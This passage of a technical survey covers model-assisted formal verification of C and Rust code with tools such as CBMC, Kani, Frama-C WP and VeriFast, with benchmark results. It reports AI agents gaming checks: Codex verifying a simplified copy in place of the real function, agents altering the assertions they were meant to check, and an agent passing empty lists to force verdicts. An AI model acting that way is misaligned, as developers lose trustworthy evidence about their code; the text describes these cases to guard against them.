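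The third stage removes most of the violations that loose assumptions cause. CBMC verified an average of 413 out of 580 properties per harness before this stage and 532 out of 539 after it. This improvement depends on the language model reading the callers correctly, whereas BMC-Agent checks the callers with a solver. AutoSOUP does reject any assumption that reduces the amount of covered code or the number of checked properties, which should prevent an error like the one in the FreeRTOS harness.

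The evaluation used 177 functions from FreeRTOS, RIOT, Zephyr and Contiki-NG. Of these, 57 together contained 60 known vulnerabilities that the researchers had reintroduced, 100 were chosen at random from code that handles untrusted data, and 20 already had harnesses written by FreeRTOS experts. The table compares AutoSOUP with the coding agent Codex on the 57 vulnerable functions. Codex received the goal and the criteria for success, but no instructions on how to choose scopes, bounds or assumptions.

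| Measure | AutoSOUP | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid harnesses | 93% | 32% |
| Known vulnerabilities exposed | 40 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Average time per harness | 130 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average language-model cost per harness | $3.00 | $0.80 |

Codex often failed to compile the real function or finish checking it, so it wrote a simpler copy and checked that instead. A pass on such a copy does not show that the real function is correct, so a reviewer should first confirm that the harness calls the function from the project's own source file. Codex missed 14 vulnerabilities because its environment models were inaccurate, while AutoSOUP missed only 2 for that reason. In 6 of its 20 misses, AutoSOUP reached the faulty code, but the callers or the default settings ruled out the fault.

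Valid harnesses were almost as common in the random selection. The reported results cover 84 functions, and 92% of them had valid harnesses, but CBMC finished checking only 76% of them. Amusuo and colleagues also reviewed some of AutoSOUP's other reports and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities that outside input can trigger. Maintainers had fixed five of these when the paper appeared.

AutoSOUP's assumptions are often close to those that experts write. For a FreeRTOS function that reads TCP options, both sets of assumptions required the packet to be long enough to hold its Ethernet, IP and TCP headers. Existing tests can also show how callers use a function, and *HarnessLLM* uses them to build harnesses for Rust.

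### Checking the stubs themselves

AutoSOUP still relies on the language model's judgement about what a stubbed function can return. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) describes a prototype from October 2026 that tests this judgement formally. The prototype takes its properties from assertions that developers have already written, so the language model only has to build the harness and the stubs.

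A *soundness guard* checks that a stub allows everything the real function can do. Formally, it requires d ⇒ A_d, where d is the real function and A_d is the stub's description of its behaviour. To test this, the agent writes a small program that calls the real function with arbitrary arguments and asserts that the result fits the stub. If CBMC finds arguments for which the assertion fails, the agent has to loosen the stub.

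A *precision guard* looks for stubs that are too loose by running CBMC on the harness and replaying any counterexample with the real functions. If the developers' assertion fails again, the agent reports a bug. Otherwise the counterexample is a false alarm, and the agent tightens the stub, which must then pass another soundness check. When CBMC finds no violation, the prototype also confirms that at least one execution reaches the end of the harness, because contradictory assumptions would make any check pass.

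Shanmuganathan and colleagues demonstrate the guards on the function `toAdd`, which should make a 16-bit number non-negative and limit it to 10. The function fails for −32,768, whose negation does not fit in 16 bits. The number stays negative, and `toAdd` returns −10, which breaks an assertion in the calling function. The agent needed four attempts to write a stub that exposed the bug.

| What the stub may return | CBMC's counterexample | Replay with the real `toAdd` |
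|---|---|---|
| Any 16-bit number | Input 0, result −67 | No failure |
| −10 to 10 | Input 0, result −4 | No failure |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | Input 0, result −10 | No failure |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | Input −32,768, result −10 | The assertion fails |

All four stubs satisfy the soundness guard. A language model that relied on the function's purpose might have written "0 to 10", which would hide the bug. The guard would reject that stub because the real function can return −10.

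The researchers tried the prototype on three historical bugs that cause assertion failures, two in the data-transfer tool curl and one in libuv, an input and output library. One of the curl assertions fails when an HTTP header has an empty name. The libuv assertion wrongly rejects the highest valid Unicode character. Building the harness takes most of the effort in projects as large as curl, which has about 630,000 lines, and the agent built one successfully in all three cases. CBMC found every bug, and the precision guard prevented 11 false reports.

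The prototype was better at confirming known bugs than at showing that a repair had worked. CBMC proved the libuv fix safe within the harness, but its results for both curl fixes were inconclusive. The prototype also had an easier task than a developer with new code, because the researchers told it which function to examine. In one curl run, the agent spotted the bug by reading the code and confirmed it by running the program, without needing CBMC to find it.

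The guards do not check whether the full program can reach the function's starting state. The harness gives the inputs and relevant global variables arbitrary values, and the replay uses the same values, so a counterexample can survive the replay even if that state is unreachable. BMC-Agent's search through the callers addresses this problem, so the two approaches would combine well.

Agents sometimes try to alter the assertions they are supposed to check, so they should be able to write only to a separate directory for harnesses and stubs. The project's source files (including assertions and headers), its build files and the scripts that run the checker should be read-only. Shanmuganathan and colleagues also block access to the Git history, where an agent could look up earlier versions instead of analysing the code.

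## Checking model-written Rust with Kani

The Rust compiler already rejects most of the memory errors that the harnesses in the previous section checked for in C. But code that compiles can still panic, for instance on an out-of-bounds index or when `unwrap()` finds no value. Its arithmetic can overflow, its `unsafe` blocks can break rules the compiler relies on, and it can compute the wrong answer. Kani, a bounded model checker developed largely at Amazon Web Services, can check for all of these.

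### From Rust to CBMC

Kani runs the ordinary Rust compiler up to the point where it would generate machine code. By then the compiler has checked the types and turned the program into its *mid-level intermediate representation* (MIR), a simplified form made of small steps and jumps. Kani adds its own checks and translates the result into the form that CBMC uses for C. CBMC then unrolls the loops and calls a solver. The paper *Kani* explains that MIR still records facts that the compiler's next stage discards, such as the fact that a `bool` can only be 0 or 1.

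| Problem | What Kani does |
|---|---|
| Bad indices, `unwrap()` on a missing value, division by zero | Checks by default |
| Integer overflow | Checks by default |
| Invalid or dangling pointers, misaligned casts | Checks by default |
| Uninitialised memory, invalid values from unsafe conversions | Checks on request, at extra cost to the solver |
| Wrong results | Checks only what an assertion or contract states |
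| Calls to code in other languages | Needs a stub |
| Violations of Rust's aliasing rules | Does not check |
| Threads and asynchronous code | Does not check |

Code that is meant to wrap around can use functions such as `wrapping_add`, which the overflow check does not flag.

### A harness for decode

This harness checks the direct Rust translation of `decode`, the version without a length check:

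```rust
#[cfg(kani)]
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(3)]
fn check_decode() {
    let msg: [u8; 8] = kani::any();
    let len: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(len <= 8);
    decode(&msg[..len]);
}
```

`kani::any()` returns an arbitrary value of the required type, and `kani::assume` discards executions that break its condition. The first line hides the harness from normal builds. The developer runs the harness with `cargo kani --harness check_decode`.

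The 4-byte message that broke the C version, `01 00 00 00` (`len` = 4, `n` = 1), also makes the Rust version fail. The first pass gives `read_u32` an empty slice, so Kani should report a failed bounds check at `p[0]`. Kani can also turn a counterexample into an ordinary Rust test that the developer can run.

Adding `if n > (buf.len() - 4) / 4 { return None; }` before `decode` creates the vector should make the check pass for every message of up to 8 bytes. This repair is better than the `buf.get` version in the section on types. That version also avoids the panic, but it reserves space for `n` words before checking that the message contains them, so a 4-byte message can request almost 16 GiB.

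A contract on `read_u32` can also state the right result:

```rust
#[kani::requires(p.len() >= 4)]
#[kani::ensures(|&result| result ==
    u32::from_le_bytes([p[0], p[1], p[2], p[3]]))]
```

To check it, a developer writes a second harness marked `#[kani::proof_for_contract(read_u32)]`. Kani assumes the precondition, runs the function on arbitrary bytes and asserts the postcondition. If a language model had reversed the byte order, the bytes `01 00 00 00` would give 16,777,216 instead of 1, and the check would fail.

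The attribute `#[kani::stub_verified(read_u32)]` then lets the harness for `decode` use the contract in place of the function. At each call to `read_u32`, Kani asserts that the slice has at least four bytes and allows any result that the postcondition permits. The original `decode` fails that assertion on the same 4-byte message.

Kani also accepts handwritten stubs, but it doesn't compare them with the functions they replace. Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, needs one for the system clock because its rate limiter depends on when the program reads the time. The stub returns any time that is not earlier than the last one it returned. With it, Kani found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its input and output budget by up to 0.01%.

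A wrong assumption can make a Kani check meaningless, just as in C. Kolyakov and colleagues found a harness in the hardware library x86_64 that was meant to separate two special addresses, A and B, from the rest. Its condition, `addr != A || addr != B`, is true of every address, so the harness for ordinary addresses excluded all inputs and passed without checking any.

### Loop contracts

Firecracker's rate limiter also computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers with Euclid's algorithm, which replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is 0. This takes at most 93 passes, so an unwinding bound of 94 covers every input. But the resulting formula is so large that Kani had not finished after an hour.

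A *loop contract* avoids the unrolling. The developer supplies an invariant, here that a is positive and that a and b have the same common divisors as the original numbers. Kani checks that the invariant holds at the start. It then sets the variables that the loop changes to arbitrary values that satisfy the invariant, and checks that one more pass preserves it. This resembles the inductive step in ESBMC's k-induction, with the invariant supplied by the developer. Another clause states that b gets smaller on every pass, to prove that the loop ends. With this contract, the check took 0.54 seconds.

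The postcondition in the function's contract requires only that the result be positive, because the solver Z3 could not use the invariant to prove that the result divides both inputs. A function that always returned 1 would meet this postcondition, so a reviewer has to read the contract to know what Kani has proved.

A loop contract could remove the limit on loop iterations in `decode`, but the harness above would still cover only messages that fit in its 8-byte array.

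### Aliasing, threads and foreign code

Kani does not check Rust's aliasing rules, which limit how pointers to the same memory may be used together. For example, the compiler assumes that no other pointer changes a value while a mutable reference to it is in use, so it may keep an old copy of the value instead of reading it again. Safe code cannot break this rule, but an `unsafe` block can create a second pointer and write through it. *Kani* calls aliasing violations the primary class of undefined behaviour in unsafe Rust, so this is a serious gap. Miri, an interpreter for Rust, detects such violations, but only in the executions it runs.

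Kani also assumes that the program runs as a single sequence of steps, so it cannot find a deadlock, or a race between threads in `unsafe` code. Generated code that uses threads or asynchronous tasks needs other tools for those parts, although Kani can still check the sequential functions they call.

### Why user-defined types are an obstacle

Kani's *Autoharness* feature generates harnesses without a language model. Each harness calls a function with `kani::any()` for each parameter, so every parameter type must implement the Rust interface `Arbitrary`, which defines how Kani produces an arbitrary value. Numbers and many standard types implement it, but types defined in the project often do not.

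Many types have rules that the compiler does not check. Rust's `Duration`, for instance, keeps its nanosecond field below one billion. `kani::any()` does not automatically enforce such rules when it fills each field with an arbitrary value, so Kani may report a panic for a value that the program could never create.

*HarnessLLM* gets around this by using a project's existing tests and public constructors. A language model splits each test into *calling scenarios*, short sequences of calls that each lead to one assertion. It removes the assertion, turns the constants into parameters, and writes code that builds arbitrary arguments through the constructors, from simple types up to complex ones. If Kani's compiler rejects the harness, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to ten times. A separate program checks that the model has not defined a duplicate of a project type just to make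 the code compile.

Constructors can be too restrictive, though. In the paper's example, the constructor for the type `Object` takes a number and a length and fills a list with copies of that number. A harness that relies on this constructor never produces a list with two different elements, so it would miss a fault that occurs only with such a list.

The evaluation used nine existing Rust libraries and the language model GPT-4.1.

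| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | 494 |
| Calling scenarios | 294 |
| Scenarios that preserved the test's behaviour | 94.66% |
| Scenarios with a compiling harness, HarnessLLM | 100% |
| Scenarios with a compiling harness, Autoharness | 41% |
| Average time per harness | 145 seconds |
| Average language-model cost per harness | $0.03 |

The researchers measured whether a scenario preserved the original behaviour by running it with the test's own constants and comparing the sequence of function calls. The 94.66% is an average of the nine libraries' rates, and pooling the scenarios gives about 93%. Autoharness did worst on the PDF library pdf-rs, where it produced harnesses for only 2 of 27 scenarios.

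The new harnesses exposed six bugs, all in pdf-rs, and the developers have fixed five. The bugs are an arithmetic overflow, four accesses outside a buffer and a string cut in the middle of a character. The paper calls them memory-safety bugs, but in safe Rust an access outside a buffer causes a panic and does not corrupt memory. One of the functions decodes text two bytes at a time and panics on an odd number of bytes. The harness exposed this because it allowed any length below ten, while the existing test used exactly ten bytes.

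### How many checks finish

Kani may still run out of time or memory on a harness that compiles. *HarnessLLM* does not report how many of its 294 harnesses Kani finished checking. The command that found the text-decoding bug also turned off unwinding assertions, so a pass with the same settings would cover only executions within the unwinding bound.

Kolyakov and colleagues ran 685 Kani tasks from 12 established projects, and 643 finished. Of the other 42, 24 ran out of time, 17 ran out of memory and one used an unsupported language feature. But these were mostly harnesses that people had written and chosen to keep, and newly generated ones may finish much less often. In Hifitime, a time library used in spaceflight, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit.

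The Hifitime harnesses were slow because Kani analysed the loop in one function, `normalize()`, again for every caller. Kani's developers had an AI coding assistant write contracts, which let Kani analyse `normalize()` once and use its contract elsewhere. Hifitime now has 153 harnesses that check results as well as panics. The work exposed six bugs, including a subtraction that should have been an addition, where an existing test had expected the wrong answer.

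Kani rejected three of the assistant's first attempts, two because the solver ran out of time and one because it did not compile. *Kani* argues that nobody needs to trust generated contracts because the tool checks each one against the code. This is true for contracts that guarantee more than the code does, but a contract that guarantees too little will pass.

### The Rust standard library

Even a program with no `unsafe` blocks of its own relies on those in Rust's standard library, so a verification effort led partly by Kani's developers checks the library. Its automated checks use 16,748 harnesses from Autoharness and take about 69 minutes for each code change. They run in parallel and reuse earlier results, which makes them almost four times faster than running in sequence. Without a contract, these harnesses cover only Kani's default checks. The effort uses the deductive verifier VeriFast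 for the modules that manipulate pointers most heavily.

*KaPilot* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the missing contracts for `unsafe` functions. It starts from the documentation instead of the code, so that the contracts do not inherit the code's bugs. One language-model agent extracts a list of safety requirements, and others write a contract and check that it covers the list. Kani then verifies the contract. If the contract passes, the system also checks that its preconditions do not contradict each other.

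The system produced a contract that Kani could verify for 88.9% of the 54 functions that already had reference contracts and 71.4% of the 70 that had none. In the first group, the new contract was at least as good as the reference for 57.4% of the functions. For roughly another three in ten, Kani verified a contract that was not as good as the reference.

A contract's strength is hard to judge, as their example for the library's `strlen` function shows. `strlen` finds the length of a text that ends in a zero byte. The precondition requires a readable zero byte somewhere after the start. The postcondition requires the byte at the returned position to be zero, but not to be the first zero, so a faulty `strlen` that skipped to a later zero byte inside the buffer would satisfy it. The accompanying harness covers 32-byte arrays, so it does not prove the contract for longer texts.

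### Claude's C Compiler

Most of this work concerns human-written Rust. The main exception is Claude's C Compiler, about 50,000 lines of Rust almost all generated by Anthropic's Claude. Sun and colleagues checked it with BMC-Agent, using Kani in place of CBMC. They confirmed seven defects through Kani's counterexamples and their own reading of the source, but do not list them individually.

The first version of their paper, from May 2026, reported 25 bugs and described them in more detail. Of these, 24 were possible panics in public functions, mostly helpers such as `read_u32` that rely on their callers to stay within bounds, the pattern from the first section. These 24 are better seen as missing safeguards because, according to the paper, no existing caller triggers a panic. That finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that an attacker could crash the compiler's linker with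 a crafted object file.

The remaining bug was a wrong result from `align_up`, which should round a number up to a multiple of another number. When the addition would overflow, the function avoids a panic by returning the original number, which may not be a multiple. For example, rounding the largest 64-bit number up to a multiple of 8 gives a result that leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. Kani found this bug only because the language model had written a postcondition that required a remainder of 0.

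Similar postconditions let Kani confirm that two hash functions match short reference formulas, for inputs up to the chosen length. They worked less well for the compiler's extended-precision floating-point numbers, where the language model's reference formulas used the wrong byte layout and caused four false alarms.

The May version found no errors in the parser, the optimiser or the generation of machine code, but this is weak evidence that those parts are correct. User-defined types were an obstacle here too. When Kani could not create arbitrary elements for a list, such as a list of tokens, BMC-Agent passed an empty list so that the function would still get a verdict. Kani may therefore have reported no errors in such a function without checking how it handles even one token.

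## Proving C functions correct with Frama-C and VeriFast

The CBMC and Kani harnesses for `decode` cover only messages up to a chosen length. A deductive verifier treats the length as an unknown number and proves that the function meets its contract for every value the precondition allows, but someone has to write the contract and the loop invariants. WP, a plug-in for Frama-C (the platform that includes the analyzer Eva), and VeriFast, from KU Leuven in Belgium, are open-source deductive verifiers for C.

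### Working backwards from the result

WP is short for *weakest precondition*. For a piece of code c and a desired result Q, wp(c, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q afterwards. For an assignment, the rule is

wp(x = e, Q) = Q with every x replaced by e

For example, if i ≤ n must hold after `i = i + 1`, then i + 1 ≤ n must hold before it. Two more rules handle sequences and branches:

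wp(c; d, Q) = wp(c, wp(d, Q))

wp(if (b) c else d, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(c, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(d, Q))

WP applies such rules from the end of a function back to its start, which turns the postcondition into a condition on the inputs. The function is correct if its precondition implies that condition. An SMT solver looks for values that break the implication, and if none exist, the proof covers every input.

For a loop, the developer supplies an invariant I, as in Kani's loop contracts. If b is the loop condition, c the body and Q whatever must hold after the loop, WP has to prove three obligations:

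- I holds before the first pass.
- I ∧ b ⇒ wp(c, I), so a pass that starts with I true leaves it true.
- I ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q, so the invariant is strong enough to be useful when the loop ends.

These obligations cover any number of passes by induction, but they don't show that the loop ends. To prove that it ends, the developer adds a *variant*, an integer expression that is never negative when a pass starts and is smaller when the pass ends.

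### Annotating the decoder

Developers write contracts for WP in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language, inside special comments that an ordinary compiler ignores. WP's support for `malloc` is limited, so in this version the caller supplies the output array and the copying loop has its own function.

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

/*@ logic integer word{L}(uint8_t *p) =
      p[0] + 256 * p[1] + 65536 * p[2] + 16777216 * p[3]; */

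/*@ requires \valid_read(p + (0 .. 3));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == word(p); */
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | (p[1] << 8) | (p[2] << 16) | ((uint32_t)p[3] << 24);
}

/*@ requires len >= 4 && n <= (len - 4) / 4;
    requires \valid_read(buf + (0 .. len - 1));
    requires \valid(out + (0 .. n - 1));
    requires \separated(buf + (0 .. len - 1), out + (0 .. n - 1));
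    assigns out[0 .. n - 1];
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==>
              out[k] == word(buf + 4 + 4 * k); */
void copy_words(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len,
                uint32_t *out, uint32_t n) {
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
        loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==>
                         out[k] == word(buf + 4 + 4 * k);
        loop assigns i, out[0 .. n - 1];
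        loop variant n - i; */
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = read_u32(buf + 4 + 4 * i);
}
```

The `requires` clauses are preconditions, the `ensures` clauses are postconditions, and `assigns` lists the memory the function may change. `word` gives the value of four bytes, least significant first. ACSL computes it with mathematical integers, which never wrap. The `\separated` clause means that the two blocks do not overlap, so storing a word cannot change bytes the loop has not yet read.

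This contract covers the result as well as memory safety, so a `read_u32` with the byte order reversed would fail its postcondition.

WP checks each function separately. Like Kani with `stub_verified`, it uses the contract of `read_u32` in place of the body, so it has to prove that `copy_words` always passes four readable bytes. Any function that calls `copy_words` must ensure that `n` is within its limit, which the original `decode` never does.

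### One obligation that holds and one that fails

The loop must preserve the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The step `i++` is an assignment, so the rule replaces i with i + 1 and gives

0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ i < n ⇒ 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n

This is true for all integers, and a solver proves it almost instantly.

The call to `read_u32` reads up to byte 4i + 7, which must be below `len`. With the limit on `n`, this follows by the same arithmetic as in the section on static analyzers. Now suppose the contract requires only `len >= 4`, which is all that the original `decode` checks. The obligation becomes

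len ≥ 4 ∧ 0 ≤ i < n ⇒ 4i + 7 < len

This is false for `len` = 4, `n` = 1 and `i` = 0, so a sound solver cannot prove it. A person can easily find these values in such a short formula, but the formula WP sends to the solver also contains facts about memory that hold for all addresses. Solvers often cannot confirm that a set of values satisfies these facts, so WP typically reports only a timeout or "unknown" for the obligation.

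That report doesn't identify the cause. According to *SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026), the specification may be wrong, the proof may need another intermediate fact, irrelevant facts may be slowing the solver down, or the formula may use a kind of arithmetic that the solver handles badly. Even a set of values could be misleading, because the program might never reach the state they describe, as with ESBMC's inductive step.

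A correct function can fail verification for the same reasons. In one of Ke and colleagues' examples, a program multiplies a 16-bit number by 6 inside a longer calculation. All the solvers timed out on the final assertion until the proof included a separate step showing that C's version of the calculation does not overflow and agrees with ordinary arithmetic. The postcondition of `read_u32` could cause similar trouble because it states a sum, while the code uses shifts and bitwise OR. The two agree because the shifted bytes never overlap, but the solver may need an extra assertion to prove this.

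### Run-time errors and the memory model

By default, WP proves the contract on the assumption that no operation in the function is undefined. The option `-wp-rte` removes most of that assumption:

```
frama-c -wp -wp-rte decode.c
```

Frama-C then inserts an assertion before each operation that could cause a run-time error, such as a memory access, a division or a signed calculation, and WP must prove these assertions too. If `read_u32` still lacked its cast, one assertion would state that `p[3] << 24` is at most 2^31 − 1, and WP could not prove it. Running WP on generated code without this option makes little sense.

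Pointers complicate the assignment rule, since a write to `out[i]` may change any other expression that refers to the same address. WP's *memory model* determines how its formulas represent such effects. The default model uses separate logical arrays for integers, floating-point numbers and addresses. This keeps the formulas simple, but the model cannot follow most casts between pointer types. A language model might well shorten `read_u32` to `*(const uint32_t *)p`, which would defeat the proof. (The shortcut also risks breaking C's alignment and aliasing rules.)

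### VeriFast and ownership of memory

Contracts like the one for `copy_words` become awkward for linked structures, where an unknown number of blocks must not overlap. VeriFast handles these with *separation logic*, in which a formula describes part of memory and gives the function permission to use it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) explains the notation. The formula `p->next |-> q` means that the field holds `q` and that the function owns this piece of memory, called a *chunk*. The operator `&*&` joins two formulas about non-overlapping memory.

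A function may use a field only while it owns the chunk. Its precondition lists the chunks that the caller hands over, and its postcondition lists those that the caller gets back. As an illustration, suppose `decode` returned its words as a linked list. This function frees the list:

```c
struct node { uint32_t word; struct node *next; };

/*@ predicate words(struct node *p) =
      p == 0 ? true :
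        p->word |-> _ &*& p->next |-> ?q &*&
        malloc_block_node(p) &*& words(q); @*/

void free_words(struct node *p)
//@ requires words(p);
//@ ensures true;
{
    //@ open words(p);
    if (p != 0) {
        free_words(p->next);
        free(p);
    }
}
```

The *predicate* `words` refers to itself, so it can describe a list of any length. `?q` gives the name `q` to the field's value, and `malloc_block_node(p)` records that the program still has to free the node. The `open` command replaces the predicate with its definition so that VeriFast can use the individual chunks, and `close` does the reverse.

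VeriFast runs the function on symbolic values, keeps track of the chunks and passes arithmetic questions to an SMT solver. If a language model put `free(p)` before the recursive call, VeriFast would reject the read of `p->next` because its chunk would be gone. If the model left out `free(p)`, VeriFast would report a leak because chunks would remain at the end. Both results hold for lists of any length.

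Larger functions need many more annotations. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a function that appends a node to a list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of annotations. The annotations include a small inductive proof that two adjoining list segments form one longer segment, which VeriFast cannot prove automatically.

Ownership also allows reasoning about threads. Two threads cannot both have write permission for the same chunk, so verified code has no data races. A lock can hold the chunks for shared data. A thread receives them when it acquires the lock and must give them back when it releases the lock. Threads that only read can each hold a fraction of a chunk.

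VeriFast also accepts Rust, including `unsafe` code, and the developer describes ownership in much the same way as for C. The verifiers Prusti, Creusot and Verus use the ownership that the Rust compiler has already checked, so safe code needs far fewer annotations about memory. With Prusti and Creusot, the developer adds contracts to ordinary Rust functions, although neither tool supports the whole language. Verus requires more work from the developer, who normally puts the code inside a special macro, keeps to a supported subset of Rust and writes proof steps next to the program. Existing code may need rewriting before Verus can check it.

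### Language models write the C and WP checks it

In the most direct experiments, people write the contract, a language model writes the function and WP checks the function against the contract. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) tried this on 15 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model received an ACSL contract and an English description of each problem. VeCoGen generated ten candidates at a time and accepted one if it compiled and WP proved all its obligations, including those for run-time errors. If none passed, the tool prompted the model for improved versions, up to ten times.

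| Language model | Problems solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 of 15 | 62 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 15 | 14 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 of 15 | 63 minutes |

GPT-3.5-turbo solved 13 problems, nine of them in the first batch, and failed on two. In one of the failures, it kept writing loops although the prompt forbade them. The English description helped more than the contract. The model again solved 13 problems with only the description, but solved just eight with only the contract.

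These problems were relatively easy to verify. The researchers chose only problems that had a known solution without loops, which would usually have required invariants, and whose contract an expert could write within three hours. The median contract had 25 lines, compared with 9 for the reference solution, so writing the function by hand would often have been less work than specifying it.

In the paper's introductory example, the ACSL contract doesn't match the English description. The task is to add two numbers. The description allows numbers as large as a million, but the contract's precondition limits them to 1,000. WP would therefore accept a function that returns the wrong sum for every larger input.

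### Truck software at Scania

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) provides a more realistic test. It presents a framework called spec2code and applies a simple version of it to three control modules from the truck maker Scania's own code. The modules warn about low steering fluid, switch on the brake lights and activate backup power steering, and none has loops or recursion. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 seven combinations of general requirements, detailed requirements and ACSL, with one attempt for each.

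| Module | GPT-4-turbo: attempts with every obligation proved | GPT-3.5: attempts with every obligation proved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fluid warning | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Brake lights | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Backup power steering | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Seven of GPT-3.5's 21 programs did not compile, while all of GPT-4-turbo's did. No program written from the general requirements alone passed, probably because those requirements leave out too much. One of them specifies little more than that the truck lights must come on when there is a brake light request.

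A full proof did not guarantee that a generated program behaved like Scania's original, and a separate equivalence tool never established that any of them did. Part of the reason is that the researchers turned the contracts' *ghost variables*, which exist only for the proof, into ordinary variables so that the generated code would compile. The contracts were also incomplete. GPT-4-turbo's five verified versions of the backup steering module fell into three groups that the tool could not show to be equivalent, and Patil and colleagues conclude that the specification allowed several interpretations.

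A larger follow-up, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), suggests that success depends heavily on the module. It tested ten language models with four prompt styles on three modules, collecting 800 programs per module. For one module, 540 programs (68%) were functionally correct, compared with 59 (7%) and 46 (6%) for the other two.

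This difference persists with newer language models. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports six sample runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o on two Scania modules. WP proved all three generated versions of a gearbox controller, each in under 20 seconds. It reached its ten-minute limit on all three generated versions of the steering fluid module, but proved the engineers' own version in about 8 seconds.

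The timeouts leave open whether the generated code was correct. Sonnet's two versions had about 180 lines, compared with 88 in the engineers' version, and WP normally needs a contract for every helper function. According to the paper, the prompts gave the plain-language requirements and the module's interface, but apparently not the ACSL contracts. A language model prompted without the contracts may write correct code that is hard to verify.

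Specifying and verifying each module took a verification engineer about two weeks, nearly all of it spent on the ACSL contracts. The contracts for the steering fluid module came to 236 lines, including those for the external functions it calls. The written requirements were so poor that the engineers had to consult the existing code to work out what they meant, which would not be possible for a new module.

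### When the language model writes the contract too

The language model can also write the contract. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 small tasks described in English. With a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced code and ACSL that WP could verify in 44% of attempts on the larger set of tasks. A search that combined and revised several candidates reached 90% in the best case. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, mostly got only the notation right. With the same search, 78% of its outputs passed Frama-C's basic checks, but WP proved only 7.5%.

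These figures measure agreement between code and contracts written by the same language model. If the model misreads the task, both can contain the same mistake. Weak contracts also pass as easily here as in Kani. The 90% is therefore not comparable with the Scania results, where engineers wrote the contracts from existing requirements.

Another approach makes the proof more trustworthy. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, by Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, uses one language model to write C from a user's specification and another to help build a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step. To make the proof easier, the system restricts which C features the generated program may use.

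Language models can also annotate existing C code. *AutoACSL* (2026) combines models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 with static analysis to infer ACSL for 604 programs. The risk of writing a bug into the contract is smaller when the property is fixed in advance. This was the case for the 1,000 C programs, averaging 1,427 lines, that Ke and colleagues took from a 2026 verification competition. Their agent repaired failed proofs by adding intermediate facts, each of which a solver had to prove. It solved 91.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.1% for CPAchecker, and gave no wrong verdicts.

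### Annotations for VeriFast

Separation logic is harder for language models. Fan and colleagues asked them to write the annotations that VeriFast needs for 303 C functions from 60 programs. The input described what each function should do, in English or as a formal contract. The researchers first tested ten models and eight prompt styles on 45 new functions that could not have been in the training data, then ran the best three models with the best prompt on the full set.

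VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and models succeeded more often when the input included a stronger contract. The functions were demanding, since 134 needed recursive predicates like `words` and 45 involved concurrency.

The researchers then repaired 50 failing functions by hand to find out what had gone wrong. They attributed 94% of the errors to gaps in knowledge of VeriFast and separation logic, such as invalid syntax or a missing `open` or `close`, and few to faulty general reasoning. Better documentation in the prompt or clearer error messages could help with such mistakes.

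The language models preserved the behaviour of the source code in 91% of cases and of the contracts in 92%. In the other cases, VeriFast may have been checking a different program or contract. A reviewer should therefore compare the annotated file with the original, ignoring the annotations, before accepting a proof.

### The Maynooth comparison

Researchers at Maynooth University in Ireland compared annotations from ordinary tools and language models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*. The section on static analyzers described the paper's test of Eva. The researchers started with 506 C files and removed 151 that were empty or incomplete, which left 355.

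The annotations came from a Python script that applies fixed patterns, Frama-C's generator of run-time error assertions, and three language models. Each model had one attempt per file and no feedback. The table shows the results when WP used the solver Z3.

| Source of the annotations | Type | WP runs | Average share of obligations proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python script | Tool | 205 | 72.6% |
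| Run-time error generator | Tool | 113 | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Language model | 147 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Language model | 175 | 82.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Language model | 133 | 83.1% |

The paper's more detailed tables swap the labels of the two tools. The labels above are probably right, because an earlier draft concludes that the run-time error generator achieved almost 100%.

The percentages are a poor guide to which source is best, because each source produced its own obligations and, judging by the number of runs, many of the 355 files seem to be missing from every average. The run-time error generator only produces annotations for the safety of operations, while a language model may also try to describe the result, which is harder to prove. Some of the language models' annotations were trivially true, so proving them with WP showed nothing about the program.

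The number of timeouts also depended heavily on the solver. On GPT-5.2's annotations, Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times and CVC4 8 times, so it is worth trying another solver before rewriting an annotation or assuming the code is wrong.

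## Checking a rewritten program against the original

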